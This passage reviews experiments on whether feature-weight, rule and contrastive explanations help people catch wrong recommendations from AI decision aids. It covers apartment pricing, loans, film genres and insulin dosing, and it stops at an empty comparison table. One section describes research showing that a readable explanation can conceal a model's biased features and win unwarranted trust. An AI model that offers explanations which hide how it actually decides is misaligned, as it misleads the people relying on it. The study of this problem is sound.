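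Gentile and colleagues very likely used ARDAS. *Evaluating Human Interaction with Explainable AI Systems*, a University of Toronto page about Gentile's project, lists Jamieson, who helped create the simulator, as a co-supervisor. In the slides on the earlier experiment, Rajabiyazdi notes that researchers have used the platform for explainable-AI experiments ever since. Rajabiyazdi's project page, *Automation Transparency in a Machine Learning (ML)-based Decision Support System*, mentions two experiments with human participants on the system. None of these sources lists Gentile's experiment among those run on ARDAS, so the match is an inference from the shared laboratory, supervisor and task.

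The content of the explanations is a plausible cause of the different results. If the simulator was the same, the plant and the kind of work are unlikely causes. Feature weights and decision rules both explain why the aid made its recommendation, while a contrastive explanation also addresses the alternative. An operator deciding whether to reject "normal" needs to know how well "minor malfunction" fits the same readings. In the cooler example, the weights show that cooling efficiency counted for too much, but they don't show that the other four features all point to a malfunction.

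The difference between the two results may also be due to chance. Each experiment had 24 participants, and the interval for feature weights in the experiment by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues is wide enough to include both an improvement in discrimination and no improvement. The results are therefore compatible with feature weights and contrastive explanations being about equally useful. The choice of measure may also matter. A test of discrimination uses both right and wrong recommendations, while the test of correct rejection in the earlier experiment used only two trials per student for each display.

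The positive result is also limited to contrastive explanations shown together with normative ones, so the improvement might come from the contrast, from having both, or from having more information on the screen. A follow-up published in 2025, again with 24 participants and the same diagnosis task, added counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the readings that would have led the aid to recommend something else. Gentile reports fewer false alarms and possible savings in time and workload, but advises caution about the benefits and calls the overall improvement in reliance minor.

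## Online experiments that compare feature weights with no explanation

Online experiments can recruit hundreds or thousands of people, so they can detect effects that the 24-student Toronto experiment would probably have missed. Most participants are members of the public, and the tasks, such as pricing an apartment or naming a film's genre, need no training. The results conflict. In three of four experiments on apartment prices, people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes on unusual apartments, but in an experiment on films, people who saw highlighted evidence accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

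### Weights and unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers short paid tasks. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but only some participants saw the model's coefficients. One version of the model used just two features:

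price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

These coefficients are a global explanation, but participants also saw the apartment's features, so they could see how much each one added to the price. The other version of the model used all eight features.

Neither version accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and the researchers used this weakness to produce large errors. They invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model prices it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than its price for the same apartment with one bathroom. Since an invented apartment has no true price, the researchers measured how far participants' estimates were from the model's.

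The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each estimate. For each of 12 new apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. The two unusual apartments always came last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

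The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the whole United States. The table shows how much closer people's estimates were to the model's inflated price when they could see the coefficients. The differences are approximate, converted from the test statistics in the paper.

| Experiment | People with a model | Difference, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
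| 2: typical US prices | 598 | 0.34 | < 0.001 |
| 3: own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4: no warning (two apartments) | 397 | 0.37 and 0.35 | < 0.001 for both |
| 4: with warning (same two apartments) | 403 | 0.00 and 0.16 | 0.996 and 0.10 |

The other unusual apartment in the first three experiments was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model's prediction for it was badly wrong. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients misjudged its price by more than people who saw only the prediction, although their estimates weren't significantly closer to the model's. People with no model did worst on the ordinary apartments but best on this one, so the model was useful in general but misled people here.

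In the third experiment, participants estimated all 12 prices before they knew there would be a model, and revised their estimates later. Seeing the coefficients made almost no difference. With 802 participants, the 95% interval for the effect was about −0.12 to 0.15, which rules out an effect as large as those in the other experiments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for the change. First, people who had already priced an apartment themselves had probably looked at its layout. Second, they saw their own earlier estimate on the screen, whereas participants in the first two experiments saw their guess at the model's prediction. Those who knew the coefficients could guess that prediction accurately, so for the odd apartments they saw a number that was far too high.

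The fourth experiment removed the guess, and the harm from the coefficients returned, so a high guess can't be the whole explanation. For the unusual apartments, half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd and that they should take it into account. The message moved estimates further from the model's inflated prices. For the 726-square-foot apartment, it also removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the disadvantage shrank from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, a reduction that could easily be due to chance.

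The researchers attribute this result to information overload, in which people occupied with the numbers overlook the strange layout. The effect of the message fits this explanation, but the experiment did not measure what people looked at. The coefficients may also have persuaded people by giving a reason for the high price. Participants gave prices instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so the experiments show weaker correction of errors but do not provide a rate of overreliance.

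### More errors with weights than without an aid

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people shown feature weights followed many wrong recommendations. Of the 26 participants, 73% used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts, so this wasn't a lay sample. Half the participants used census profiles to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five.

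Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the aid's recommendations. Eight recommendations came with LIME weights. The other eight came with examples, which were two similar past cases with the aid's predictions and the true answers. Three recommendations in each set of eight were wrong. The percentages below are shares of correct decisions, calculated from the paper's counts.

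| Task and explanation | Aid wrong: alone | Aid wrong: with aid | Aid right: alone | Aid right: with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, feature weights | 36% | 18% | 74% | 86% |
| Income, examples | 46% | 38% | 72% | 91% |
| Biographies, feature weights | 44% | 23% | 72% | 89% |
| Biographies, examples | 51% | 49% | 63% | 85% |

The income question has only two answers, so anyone who gave a wrong answer after wrong advice had accepted the advice. With weights, participants accepted 82% of the wrong recommendations and 86% of the right ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. With examples, they accepted 62% of the wrong recommendations and 91% of the right ones.

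But nobody in this experiment saw a recommendation without an explanation, so the fall from 36% to 18% combines the effect of the weights with the effect of the advice. A recommendation alone might have misled people just as often. The comparison between weights and examples is fairer, although the examples had the advantage of showing whether the aid had been right about similar cases. Each row of the table also covers only 13 people and 39 wrong recommendations.

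The recordings of participants thinking aloud show more about how weights fail. In 18 cases, participants had the right answer on their own, then gave a wrong one after seeing wrong advice with weights. In eight of these, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the aid. In six, they found the weights convincing, and in four, they disagreed with the weights but followed the recommendation. One participant complained that the highlighted words in the biographies made them "think less".

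The weights contained a clue that a recommendation might be wrong, but participants hardly used it. When the weights for and against an answer nearly cancel out, the case is a close one for the model. By the researchers' measure, the weights were nearly balanced in 53% of the wrong recommendations but only 18% of the right ones. Yet when the recommendation was wrong, participants answered correctly about as often with nearly balanced weights (22%) as with other weights (19%). Few participants mentioned the balance of the weights.

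### Highlighted sentences in film summaries

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) had a more encouraging result in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*. They asked 200 people on Mechanical Turk to check a system that assigns films to genres based on their plot summaries. The system gave each film two or three genres, and participants accepted the recommendation if they thought every genre was correct. Each person judged 40 films, ten with each of four displays, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

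One display had no explanation. Another showed the system's confidence in each genre as a percentage. A third let people click on a genre to highlight the sentences that had counted towards it, with stronger colors for more influential sentences. These highlights show feature weights for whole sentences instead of single words. The fourth display had both the highlights and the confidence percentages.

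| Display | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81% | 66% | 57.7% | 0.48 |
| Confidence values | 82% | 67% | 57.7% | 0.49 |
| Highlights | 80% | 59% | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| Highlights and confidence values | 83% | 59% | 62.2% | 0.73 |

The paper does not report *d′* or how often participants accepted wrong advice, but both can be calculated from its averages. Qu and colleagues do write that participants in the best condition still accepted about 40% of false positives, meaning films with at least one wrong genre. The averages show that participants accepted 59% of false positives, and the 40% figure matches the share of accepted films that were false positives.

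People accepted significantly fewer recommendations with highlights alone than with no explanation, and nearly all of the reduction was in wrong recommendations. Accuracy rose from 57.7% with no explanation to 60.4% with highlights alone and 62.2% with both highlights and confidence values, but only the rise to 62.2% was statistically significant. Confidence values alone did not improve accuracy. When people had both, they spent more of their highlighting time on particular genres, perhaps because they used low percentages to decide where to look. Participants took about 45 seconds per film with every display.

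One of the errors shows how the highlights could help. The system had labelled a film "Crime", and the sentence it highlighted most strongly introduced an insurance agent in Los Angeles. The word "agent" had probably misled the model, but a reader could see that the sentence had nothing to do with crime.

Qu and colleagues also suggest that explanations help most with difficult genres. For films that the system labelled "Period Piece", accuracy rose from 38% without an explanation to 51% with highlights, possibly because the sentences taught people what the genre means. But this was the only one of 16 genres for which the effect of the display differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 16.

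### Knowledge of the task and evidence that people can check

Results can also differ between tasks within one study. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and what kind of forest covers a piece of land. Feature weights helped only on the reoffending task, which participants felt they knew more about. But Chen and colleagues list this study among those in which weights increased overreliance compared with advice alone, so the weights may have helped by leading people to accept more correct recommendations.

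Operators need some knowledge of the subject to judge whether feature weights make sense. Anyone who reads English and knows roughly what a crime film is can judge whether a sentence about an insurance agent belongs in one. A bar showing that a person's age raised their predicted income is much harder to judge. The age is on the screen, but few people know how much age affects income, let alone for one occupation in one part of the country. Few people know how much an extra bathroom adds to the price of a home on the Upper West Side, either.

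Readers who are shown the evidence can use it only if they know what it indicates. In their hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues highlighted words for participants, but most people have little idea which words give away a fake review. The highlights had no clear effect on how often participants kept a right answer when the advice was wrong.

People can also fail to use knowledge they already have. Participants in the apartment experiments didn't need property expertise to see that three bathrooms would be strange in a one-bedroom apartment. When a message pointed this out, they corrected the model more. Their difficulty was at least partly that they hadn't noticed the oddity, and a table of coefficients draws attention to the model's arithmetic instead of the apartment.

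The biographies in the experiment by Chen and colleagues do not fit this account well. The highlighted words were easy to read and the professions were familiar, yet participants did much worse on wrong recommendations than they had alone. The highlights may look harmful partly because the experiment did not compare them with unexplained advice. In the film experiment, people accepted 66% of wrong recommendations even without an explanation, so a comparison with unaided decisions might have made the highlights there look harmful too.

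The format may also have mattered. LIME highlighted separate words as soon as a biography appeared, and one participant described scanning the colored words instead of reading the text. The film system highlighted whole sentences, which keep their context, and only when a person asked. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people the same biographies with no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences, and by varying whether the highlights appear automatically. Until then, the idea that weights help when people can check the evidence is a reasonable hypothesis that only a few experiments support.

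### Judging a recommendation by its features

People who can't check a recommendation directly may ask whether the features behind it look legitimate. A loan officer will probably be satisfied to see that the aid gave weight to income, but will be suspicious if it gave weight to the applicant's first name. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this kind of judgment with biographies of teachers and professors. An aid predicted each person's occupation, and participants decided whether to override it. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others words related to gender, such as "he" or "she".

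*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the aid when the highlights were on gendered words than when they were on job-related words. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted suspected gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. The 4.5-point difference is between two kinds of highlight, so it doesn't show how either compares with no explanation.

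Suspicion of a feature leads to correct rejections only if the feature appears more often in wrong recommendations than in right ones. Even then, a modest difference isn't enough when the aid is usually right. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{suspicious})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{suspicious})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{suspicious}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{suspicious}\mid\text{right})}$$

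Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time on a question with two answers, so the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1/4. For an operator with no other information, overriding every suspicious recommendation improves accuracy only if suspicious features are more than four times as common in wrong recommendations as in right ones. If they are three times as common, a suspicious recommendation still has a 57% chance of being right. Overriding could still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection.

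A feature's weight can also look wrong when it isn't. The eight-feature apartment model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, as if more rooms made an apartment cheaper. The weight makes statistical sense because the number of rooms is correlated with the number of bedrooms, which the model counts separately, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have taken it for an error. Chen and colleagues observed participants rejecting correct answers in this way. In 6 of 95 cases, participants had the right answer on their own and the aid gave the same answer, but they changed to a wrong one after seeing the weights, mostly because they disagreed with some detail of them. When participants saw examples instead of weights, this happened in none of 88 cases.

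The opposite failure is a wrong recommendation supported by relevant features. Suppose a biography describes a professor who studies how children learn to read, and the aid recommends "teacher" and highlights "schools" and "children". Both words are relevant to the job, so the explanation passes the check even though the recommendation is wrong. If the professor is a woman, the error also fits a stereotype. Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations that looked relevant to the task led people to rely on the aid in a way that reinforced stereotypical errors. They conclude that feature-based explanations aren't a reliable way to make decisions fairer.

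The check works best when the feature itself is the error. The patient ID number in the example by Ribeiro and colleagues has no medical meaning, so a diagnosis based on it is suspect whatever the patient's condition. In the Toronto experiment, the company's list of permitted sensors gave students a clear standard for spotting a wrong feature. Gendered words in a biography are a weaker sign of error, because a model can give them weight and still have enough other evidence to predict the occupation correctly.

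### Weights and written reasons for car prices

Two later experiments on car prices show how explanations can make people more willing to follow advice in general. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They asked each person whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000. The advice was wrong half the time, and 102 participants saw SHAP weights with it.

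After seeing the advice, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so they ended up with slightly fewer right answers. The correlations in the paper imply that people who saw SHAP weights made about 0.3 more switches to wrong answers than people who didn't, and about 0.1 more to right answers. Neither difference is statistically significant.

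Matschak and colleagues draw their main conclusions from a questionnaire. People who saw the weights rated the aid as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with these opinions switched to wrong answers more often. But among people with the same opinions, those who found the aid more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. The researchers interpret this to mean that transparency encourages both scrutiny of the aid and deference to it.

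The evidence for that interpretation is fairly weak. Participants filled in the questionnaire after judging the cars, so someone who had followed the aid several times might have called it competent to justify following it. The overall association between transparency and switching was also almost identical for right and wrong advice (0.174 and 0.173). That looks more like a general readiness to accept advice than a particular tendency to accept wrong advice.

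The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested written explanations instead of feature weights. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, produced advice and short explanations of it from photographs and technical details. Half of the participants saw the explanations. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the advice was wrong for a quarter of the cars.

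The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). Participants overrode close to 40% of wrong advice with or without them. This null result is more informative than the one from Toronto because it comes from 960 decisions about wrong advice. If people without explanations override 40% of wrong advice, the 95% interval for people with explanations runs from about 32% to 44%. Explanations of this kind might make people override wrong advice somewhat less often, but are unlikely to make them do so much more often, at least for these cars.

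The explanations raised acceptance of right advice by 4.7 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 2.3 points. These changes improve people's overall accuracy when the aid is right three-quarters of the time, but would reduce it if the aid were right less than about a third of the time.

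## Online experiments that include decision rules

Fewer online experiments have tested decision rules than feature weights, and none has shown that rules help people reject wrong recommendations. In direct comparisons of the two, people accepted wrong recommendations about equally often with either, although the estimates are imprecise. In one comparison, weights made people more willing to accept correct recommendations.

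### Loan requests with a confidence score

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people on Prolific to approve or reject loan requests. They split them among six displays, with about 48 people each. One group had no aid. Another saw the aid's recommendation, its confidence as a percentage, and a note that it had been right 83% of the time on test data.

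The other four groups saw all of this plus an explanation. One group saw SHAP weights in a bar chart. Another saw a rule from Anchors in a table with one condition per row, along with the rule's precision and coverage. The third saw the three most similar past applicants and the aid's predictions for them. The fourth saw three counterfactual applicants, altered so that the aid would recommend the opposite.

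Participants practised on eight loans, learning the true answer after each, and then judged eight more without feedback, earning £0.12 for each correct answer. Few participants knew anything about lending. The aid was wrong about three of the final eight loans, so its accuracy was 62.5%, well below the advertised 83%.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Cau and Spano don't report how often people accepted wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but they give an acceptance rate for each loan. These rates match counts out of 240, so they must include everyone who had an aid, even the group without an explanation.

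| Recommendation | Aid's confidence | Aid's answer | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Approve | 90.4% |
| Right | High | Reject | 85.4% |
| Right | Low | Approve | 71.2% |
| Right | Low | Approve | 56.2% |
| Right | Low | Reject | 44.2% |
| Wrong | High | Approve | 85.4% |
| Wrong | High | Reject | 72.9% |
| Wrong | Low | Approve | 72.1% |

On average, people accepted 69.5% of the right recommendations and 76.8% of the wrong ones, so they discriminated worse than chance. Much of the problem came from the confidence score. High confidence multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 3.4, but in this set of loans the aid was right about three of the four low-confidence loans and only two of the four high-confidence ones. Among the high-confidence loans alone, people accepted more of the right recommendations (88%) than of the wrong ones (79%). With so few loans, the peculiarities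 of a single applicant could account for much of any of these differences.

Feature weights came closer than decision rules to significantly improving accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.4 (p = 0.035), but Cau and Spano had set a threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the groups showed no significant differences. They also do not report that weights or rules had a different effect when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong.

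The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For each display, 48 people judged three loans with wrong recommendations, giving 144 decisions. Based on the standard error that Cau and Spano report for counterfactuals, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if a display raised correct rejection from 23% to about 39%.

Counterfactuals may have had an effect of about that size. If Cau and Spano coded their model in the usual way, the coefficient of 0.87 for counterfactuals is the effect on accuracy when the aid is wrong, and adding the interaction of −0.84 gives an effect of only 0.03 when the aid is right. People with counterfactuals would then have had about 2.4 times the odds of a correct rejection, and would have accepted right recommendations about as often as without them. The separate analysis of acceptance supports this reading, because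 its interaction of 0.98 is close to the 0.90 that the two effects on accuracy imply. Cau and Spano, however, describe counterfactuals as improving accuracy overall and as increasing acceptance of right recommendations.

This result is exploratory and based on three loans. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than weights. Still, the result resembles the Toronto result on contrastive explanations, which, like counterfactuals, address the alternative answer.

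In their comments, twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to follow, and twelve complained that the rules lacked reasoning. Of those who saw weights, eight found them helpful and ten wanted to know where the weights came from.

Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Participants with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others (p = 0.78) and found the task no easier (p = 0.47), although Cau and Spano had expected them to benefit more from explanations. Whatever their need for cognition, participants ranked the applicant's details as most important, then the explanation, and then the aid's prediction, confidence and stated accuracy. For high-confidence recommendations, though, they ranked the information about the aid above the explanation.

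### Weights against rules in loans and hiring

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalyzed the loan data together with data from their hiring experiment, in which people screened job candidates with help from an aid. The analysis covers 242 participants and compares local feature weights with what the researchers call model-centric explanations. These were the Anchors rules in the loan task and summaries of the model's general behavior, such as global rule sets, in the hiring task.

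The label "model-centric" is misleading for the loans, because an Anchors rule explains a single recommendation, as SHAP weights do. Only the loan half of the data therefore compares weights with rules for the same case. In the hiring half, the two types of explanation also differ in scope, since one covers a single candidate and the other covers the whole model.

When the aid was right, people with weights were more likely to choose the correct answer (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.03). The coefficients correspond to a rise from 49% to 59% for low-confidence recommendations and from 73% to 81% for high-confidence ones. Whether weights also helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones depends on what happened when the aid was wrong.

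For wrong recommendations, the researchers looked only at those with low confidence, which left 133 decisions. The loan task had just one such loan, and about 96 people saw it with either weights or a rule. Roughly 70% of the data must therefore concern one applicant. The coefficients imply these rates of overreliance:

| Need for cognition | Feature weights | Model-centric explanation |
|---|---|---|
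| Low | 62% | 81% |
| High | 80% | 67% |

Cau and Spano conclude that weights protect people who don't enjoy effortful thinking (those with a low need for cognition) and mislead people who do. They suggest a display might emphasise weights for the first group and withhold or reframe them for the second when the aid's confidence is low. The evidence is too weak to justify this, because the interaction is barely significant (p = 0.041) and the 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 1.1 to 25. The difference among people with a low need for cognition isn't significant on its own (p = 0.10).

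The paper's text also gives quite different rates, which fall from 28% to 11% with feature weights for people with a low need for cognition and rise from 17% to 24% for the others. The rates in the table above are more believable, because those in the text don't follow from the printed coefficients and are hard to reconcile with the loan experiment, where 72% of people accepted the wrong low-confidence recommendation.

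Averaged over the two personality groups, the odds of overreliance with weights were about 0.9 times the odds with rules or summaries. The interval, estimated from the printed standard errors, is roughly 0.4 to 1.9. The weights produced a modest gain on right recommendations, but they could have helped or harmed considerably on wrong ones.

### Everyday questions with a wrong suggestion

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) tested a larger set of formats. They gave 286 people on Mechanical Turk short multiple-choice questions that needed only common sense. In one practice question, a runner training for a marathon is injured, and the participant has to say whether the injury was to the elbow, neck, knee or back. A virtual agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each question.

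Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The feature weights were relevance scores for details in the story. The decision tree was a flow chart of three true-or-false checks that led to the suggested answer. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and when a suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to each format when its content favors the suggestion. It cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because there was no model.

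The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. After each question, participants learned the correct answer and their running score. To discourage them from carrying trust over from one question to the next, the instructions said that a different agent had answered each one.

Silva and colleagues measured compliance by counting how often people chose the agent's answer. They found no significant differences in compliance between the eight displays, whether the suggestions were right or wrong, and none in accuracy or completion time. They don't report the compliance counts for each display. About 36 people used each display and each person saw five wrong suggestions, which gives around 180 decisions on wrong suggestions per display, slightly more than in the loan experiment.

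Participants also rated how much they agreed with each suggestion, and these ratings did differ between formats. A negative number in the table means that people on average disagreed with the wrong suggestions. Silva and colleagues give exact averages for three formats and only the sign for the others.

| Display | Compliance with wrong suggestions | Average agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
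| Decision tree | No significant difference | +10.8 |
| Similar past cases | No significant difference | Positive |
| Share of experts choosing the answer | No significant difference | Positive |
| Sentence naming the main feature | No significant difference | −13.5 |
| Feature weights | No significant difference | −13.7 |
| Counterfactual | No significant difference | Negative |
| Probability of each answer | No significant difference | Negative |
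| No explanation | No significant difference | Negative |

The 24-point gap between trees and weights is about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.018). People with trees also agreed more with right suggestions, but only by nine points (about 71 against 62, worked back from the averages over all questions). The ratings therefore suggest that people told right from wrong suggestions better with weights. They had rated the two formats as equally understandable, so confusion about what the weights meant doesn't seem to explain the difference.

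A tree may be more persuasive because, much like an argument, it takes the reader through a series of statements, each true of the story, to an answer. A list of scores doesn't build towards an answer in this way, and a reader may notice that the top-scoring detail has little to do with the suggested answer. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The analysis also treats every rating as independent, although each person gave about five ratings of wrong suggestions. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of just 0.2, the difference between trees and weights would no longer be significant after the correction for comparing eight displays. Silva and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from single rating questions and put these results in an appendix.

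Even if the difference in agreement is real, it didn't detectably change what people chose. Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that people may accept suggestions they disagree with, perhaps because the agent always sounded confident or because an earlier mistake had made them less confident in themselves.

### Rules added to a bare recommendation

The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues included no feature weights, but it provides far more data on wrong recommendations than any comparison above. They recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk. Half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and half judged whether people in census data had a high income. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the aid's recommendation, and 50 saw the recommendation with an Anchors rule. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

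The aid was right about 69% of the defendants and 84% of the incomes. Participants who saw a rule were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the recommendation, either on income (p = 0.28) or on reoffending (p > 0.75). Participants accepted right recommendations more often than wrong ones, particularly on the income task. The rules did not significantly affect how often participants accepted recommendations (p = 0.62) or how much more often they accepted right ones than wrong ones.

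The aid's error rates imply that the group with rules and the group without them each judged about 1,170 wrong recommendations. A large effect of rules on correct rejection would probably have shown up here, at least for people with no training in the subject. Alufaisan and colleagues show the acceptance rates only in a graph that pools the two displays, so we can't tell how small an effect they could have detected.

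Many participants may not have read the rules closely. They spent about 1.6 seconds longer per case on the income task, which has more features, but adding a rule did not significantly change their time. At the end, the researchers asked participants about their strategies. Of the 135 who had seen recommendations and gave a usable answer, 80 mentioned only the data about the person, 39 mentioned both the data and the aid, and 16 said they had mainly followed the aid.

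Reading the rules more closely might not have helped much. An invented example is "IF the defendant has more than three prior offences AND is under 25, THEN will reoffend". The rule adds only that these facts are enough for the aid to predict reoffending, and a layperson cannot judge whether they should be. Feedback on 50 cases helps little, because people with similar records often behave differently.

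### Knowing the deciding factor without deciding better

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured people's understanding of an aid in one experiment and their decisions in another. Each had 45 participants, 15 per display. The researchers paid travel expenses, so people apparently came to a laboratory instead of taking part online. The participants were healthy and imagined that they had type 1 diabetes. Before each meal they had to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, based on three facts about their situation, such as the temperature, their planned exercise and how long they had slept.

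An aid recommended a dose and gave a rule, a pair of examples or no explanation. The rules were contrastive. For example, a rule might be that the aid recommended a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have recommended a normal dose above 30 degrees. Each pair of examples consisted of one similar past situation in which the same recommendation had proved correct and another in which a different dose had been right.

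In the first experiment, participants studied 18 cases with the aid's recommendations. They then saw 30 new cases without recommendations, predicted what the aid would recommend (a form of forward simulation) and named the factor that would decide it. People who had studied the rules named the deciding factor correctly more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation (p < 0.001 for both). But they weren't significantly better at predicting the recommendation.

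Participants with explanations felt more strongly that they understood the aid than participants without explanations did. Across all participants, this feeling was unrelated to how well they predicted the aid's recommendations (r = −0.007).

In the second experiment, 45 other people learned from 18 cases with feedback and then made 30 decisions with the aid's recommendation and explanation in view. This time the aid was wrong a third of the time, because some of its thresholds were wrong:

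| Factor | Correct threshold | Aid's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exercise (lower dose) | More than 17 minutes | More than 20 minutes |
| Temperature (higher dose) | Above 26 °C | Above 31 °C |
| Expected tension (higher dose) | Above 3, "a little tense" | Above 4, "quite tense" |

At 28 °C, for example, the heat was a reason for a higher dose, but the aid did not account for it. People accepted the aid's recommendations more often with rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001) than with no explanation, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.19).

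van der Waa and colleagues write that explanations persuaded people to follow the aid even when it was wrong. They counted acceptances of right and wrong recommendations together, however, so the result shows only that people accepted more. The accuracy figures don't settle the matter either, because accepting more of everything raises accuracy when the aid is usually right. In this experiment, accepting 12 percentage points more of both right and wrong recommendations would have raised accuracy by 4 points. The researchers did see small improvements in accuracy, too small to be significant, and a general increase in acceptance would be enough to produce them.

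The two experiments together suggest how a rule can show people what decided a recommendation without helping them make their own decision. A rule states the deciding factor, so naming it later takes little more than memory. Predicting a new recommendation also requires knowing the threshold and having some idea of which factor takes precedence when two conflict. Rejecting a wrong recommendation requires knowing what the threshold *should* be, which the rule doesn't include. Participants had to work that out from the feedback on 18 cases, only six of which had a wrong recommendation.

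The loan officer from the earlier example is in a similar position, because the rule gives no reason for setting the limit at 40%. Unlike a threshold alone, a reason can be checked against other knowledge. Several participants in the diabetes experiments found the explanations useful but asked why a factor called for a different dose.

Explanations also had limited room to improve how well people named the factor. People without any explanation already got nearly 70% right, compared with 33% for guessing, probably because the links between the factors and insulin were fairly intuitive. Different people took part in the two experiments, so it is unknown whether those who understood the aid best also made the best decisions.

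### A readable rule that isn't faithful

A clear rule can also mislead people about which factors a model uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied rule explanations that left out a model's use of objectionable features. They started from the premise that an explanation can have high fidelity, meaning that its answers nearly always match the model's, and still not reflect the model's biases. In a study with domain experts, they showed that such explanations could mislead people into trusting an untrustworthy model.

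An invented case shows how this is possible. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one district, 200 applicants out of 1,000, and approves everyone else. It ignores debt entirely. But 190 of the 200 people in the district have a debt ratio of at least 40%, compared with 30 of the 800 elsewhere. Now consider this explanation:

IF the debt ratio is at least 40%, THEN refuse; otherwise approve.

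The explanation matches the model for 190 people in the district and 770 people outside it, so its fidelity is 96%. A loan officer who reads it will see a respectable reason for each refusal. The officer may well check the debt ratio, find it correct and accept the recommendation with more confidence. An explanation that named the district would have given the officer a reason to object, much like the patient ID number in the medical example.

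Testing the rule on artificial applicants could show that it is misleading. If the software generated applicants with high debt ratios and drew their districts at random in the original proportions, the model would refuse only 20% of them. Anchors estimates precision on generated cases, so it protects against this problem only if the generator breaks the link between debt and district.

Feature weights can have the same problem as rules. A list of weights fitted to the same 1,000 applicants could also attribute the model's decisions to debt if it left out the district. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured trust in a model, not whether people rejected individual recommendations, so their result doesn't show how many more errors people would accept. But it does mean that a display may not help people find a fault, even if it is easy to read and agrees with the model's outputs.

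### Which comparisons are direct

A direct comparison tests weights and rules within one experiment, by showing them to different people or to the same people at different times. An indirect comparison sets an experiment on rules against a separate experiment on weights, each with its own baseline. Indirect comparisons provide much weaker evidence because the tasks, participants and error rates differ as well as the explanations. The results of experiments on weights alone also conflict, so they provide no consistent standard for judging rules.

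There are fewer direct comparisons than there appear to be, because the analysis of loans and hiring reuses people from the loan experiment. An earlier stock-market experiment may provide one more. Cau and Spano report that people in that experiment accepted confident but wrong recommendations more often with examples than with either weights or rules, but they don't say how weights and rules compared with each other.

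Every result in the table that favors one format favors weights, but each is small or fragile, and none shows an increase in correct rejection.

| Experiment | Type of comparison | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Points toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
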